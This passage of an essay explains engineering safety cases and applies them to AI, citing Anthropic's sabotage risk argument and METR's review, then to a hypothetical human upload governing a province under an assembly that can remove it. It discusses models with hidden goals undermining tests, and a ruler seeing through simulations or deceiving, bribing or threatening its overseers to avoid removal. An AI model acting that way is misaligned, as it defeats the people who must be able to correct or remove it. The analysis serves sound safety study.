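Engineers combine such different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims, gives the evidence for each and explains why that evidence supports it. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other dangerous industries later adopted them.

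AI companies have begun to write similar arguments. In a February 2026 report on its models, Anthropic based its argument about sabotage on separate claims. It set out what earlier models and the training gave reason to expect, and argued that its tests had found no dangerous and coherent hidden goals and that the models could not have undermined those tests. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the argument in another part of the February report, on AI taking over research and development, did not adequately support its conclusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk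 of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

Feakins and colleagues think that most safety cases for AI rely mainly on developers having found nothing seriously wrong when they tested the finished system, and leave out an important argument about how the system was designed. Aircraft engineers test engines, for instance by checking what happens when birds hit them, but they consider an aircraft safe largely because of careful decisions made throughout its design. Nobody designed the human brain to be safe with power, so an upload's safety case could use that kind of argument only for the institutions and restrictions around the upload.

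Suppose the stated use is to govern a province of five million people for four years, as a single copy at human speed, with an elected assembly that can remove the upload at any time. A case for this might contain the following claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The upload has the original person's character | Both face the same decisions; friends compare them | Whatever decides conduct survived the copying |
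| It governs fairly while others can remove it | Staged increases from a village to 2.5 million people | Conduct does not change at the last doubling |
| It would govern fairly even if nobody could remove it | Simulated transfers of power; inspection of its motives | It treats a convincing simulation as real |
| It remains the mind that people tested | Human speed, human colleagues, yearly restoration | A year in office changes it little |
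| If it governs badly, the assembly will remove it | Independent audits; unannounced removal drills | It cannot deceive, frighten or disable the assembly |

This would be a fairly strong case, because if one claim fails, another may still hold. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5 percent chance that the upload starts to govern badly and a 2 percent chance that the assembly fails to remove it. If these are independent, the chance of both is one in a thousand. But they aren't independent, since a corrupt ruler would bribe or threaten the assembly first. If the assembly failed 20 percent of the time against such a ruler, the overall risk would be one in a hundred. The claim about removal is therefore the weakest step. The drills show that the assembly can remove an upload that doesn't resist, so the case still needs evidence about one that does.

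If the stated use is instead to govern the world permanently, there is no assembly, so nearly everything depends on the claim that the upload would govern fairly even if nobody could remove it. That claim is then by far the weakest step in the case. The only evidence for it comes from simulations that the upload may have seen through and from inspections that nobody yet knows how to interpret. METR said that it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody could collect such evidence about permanent rule before deciding whether to allow it.

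Safety cases have critics even where the use is modest. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose objection Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks they worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that an upload is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that approves what its writers had already decided to do. Feakins and colleagues reply that the writers of a proper safety case have to keep revising it as they learn more, from the system's first design until its retirement. The assembly could read each revision of the provincial governor's safety case and withdraw its permission, but if an upload ruled the world permanently, only the upload itself could act on a revision.
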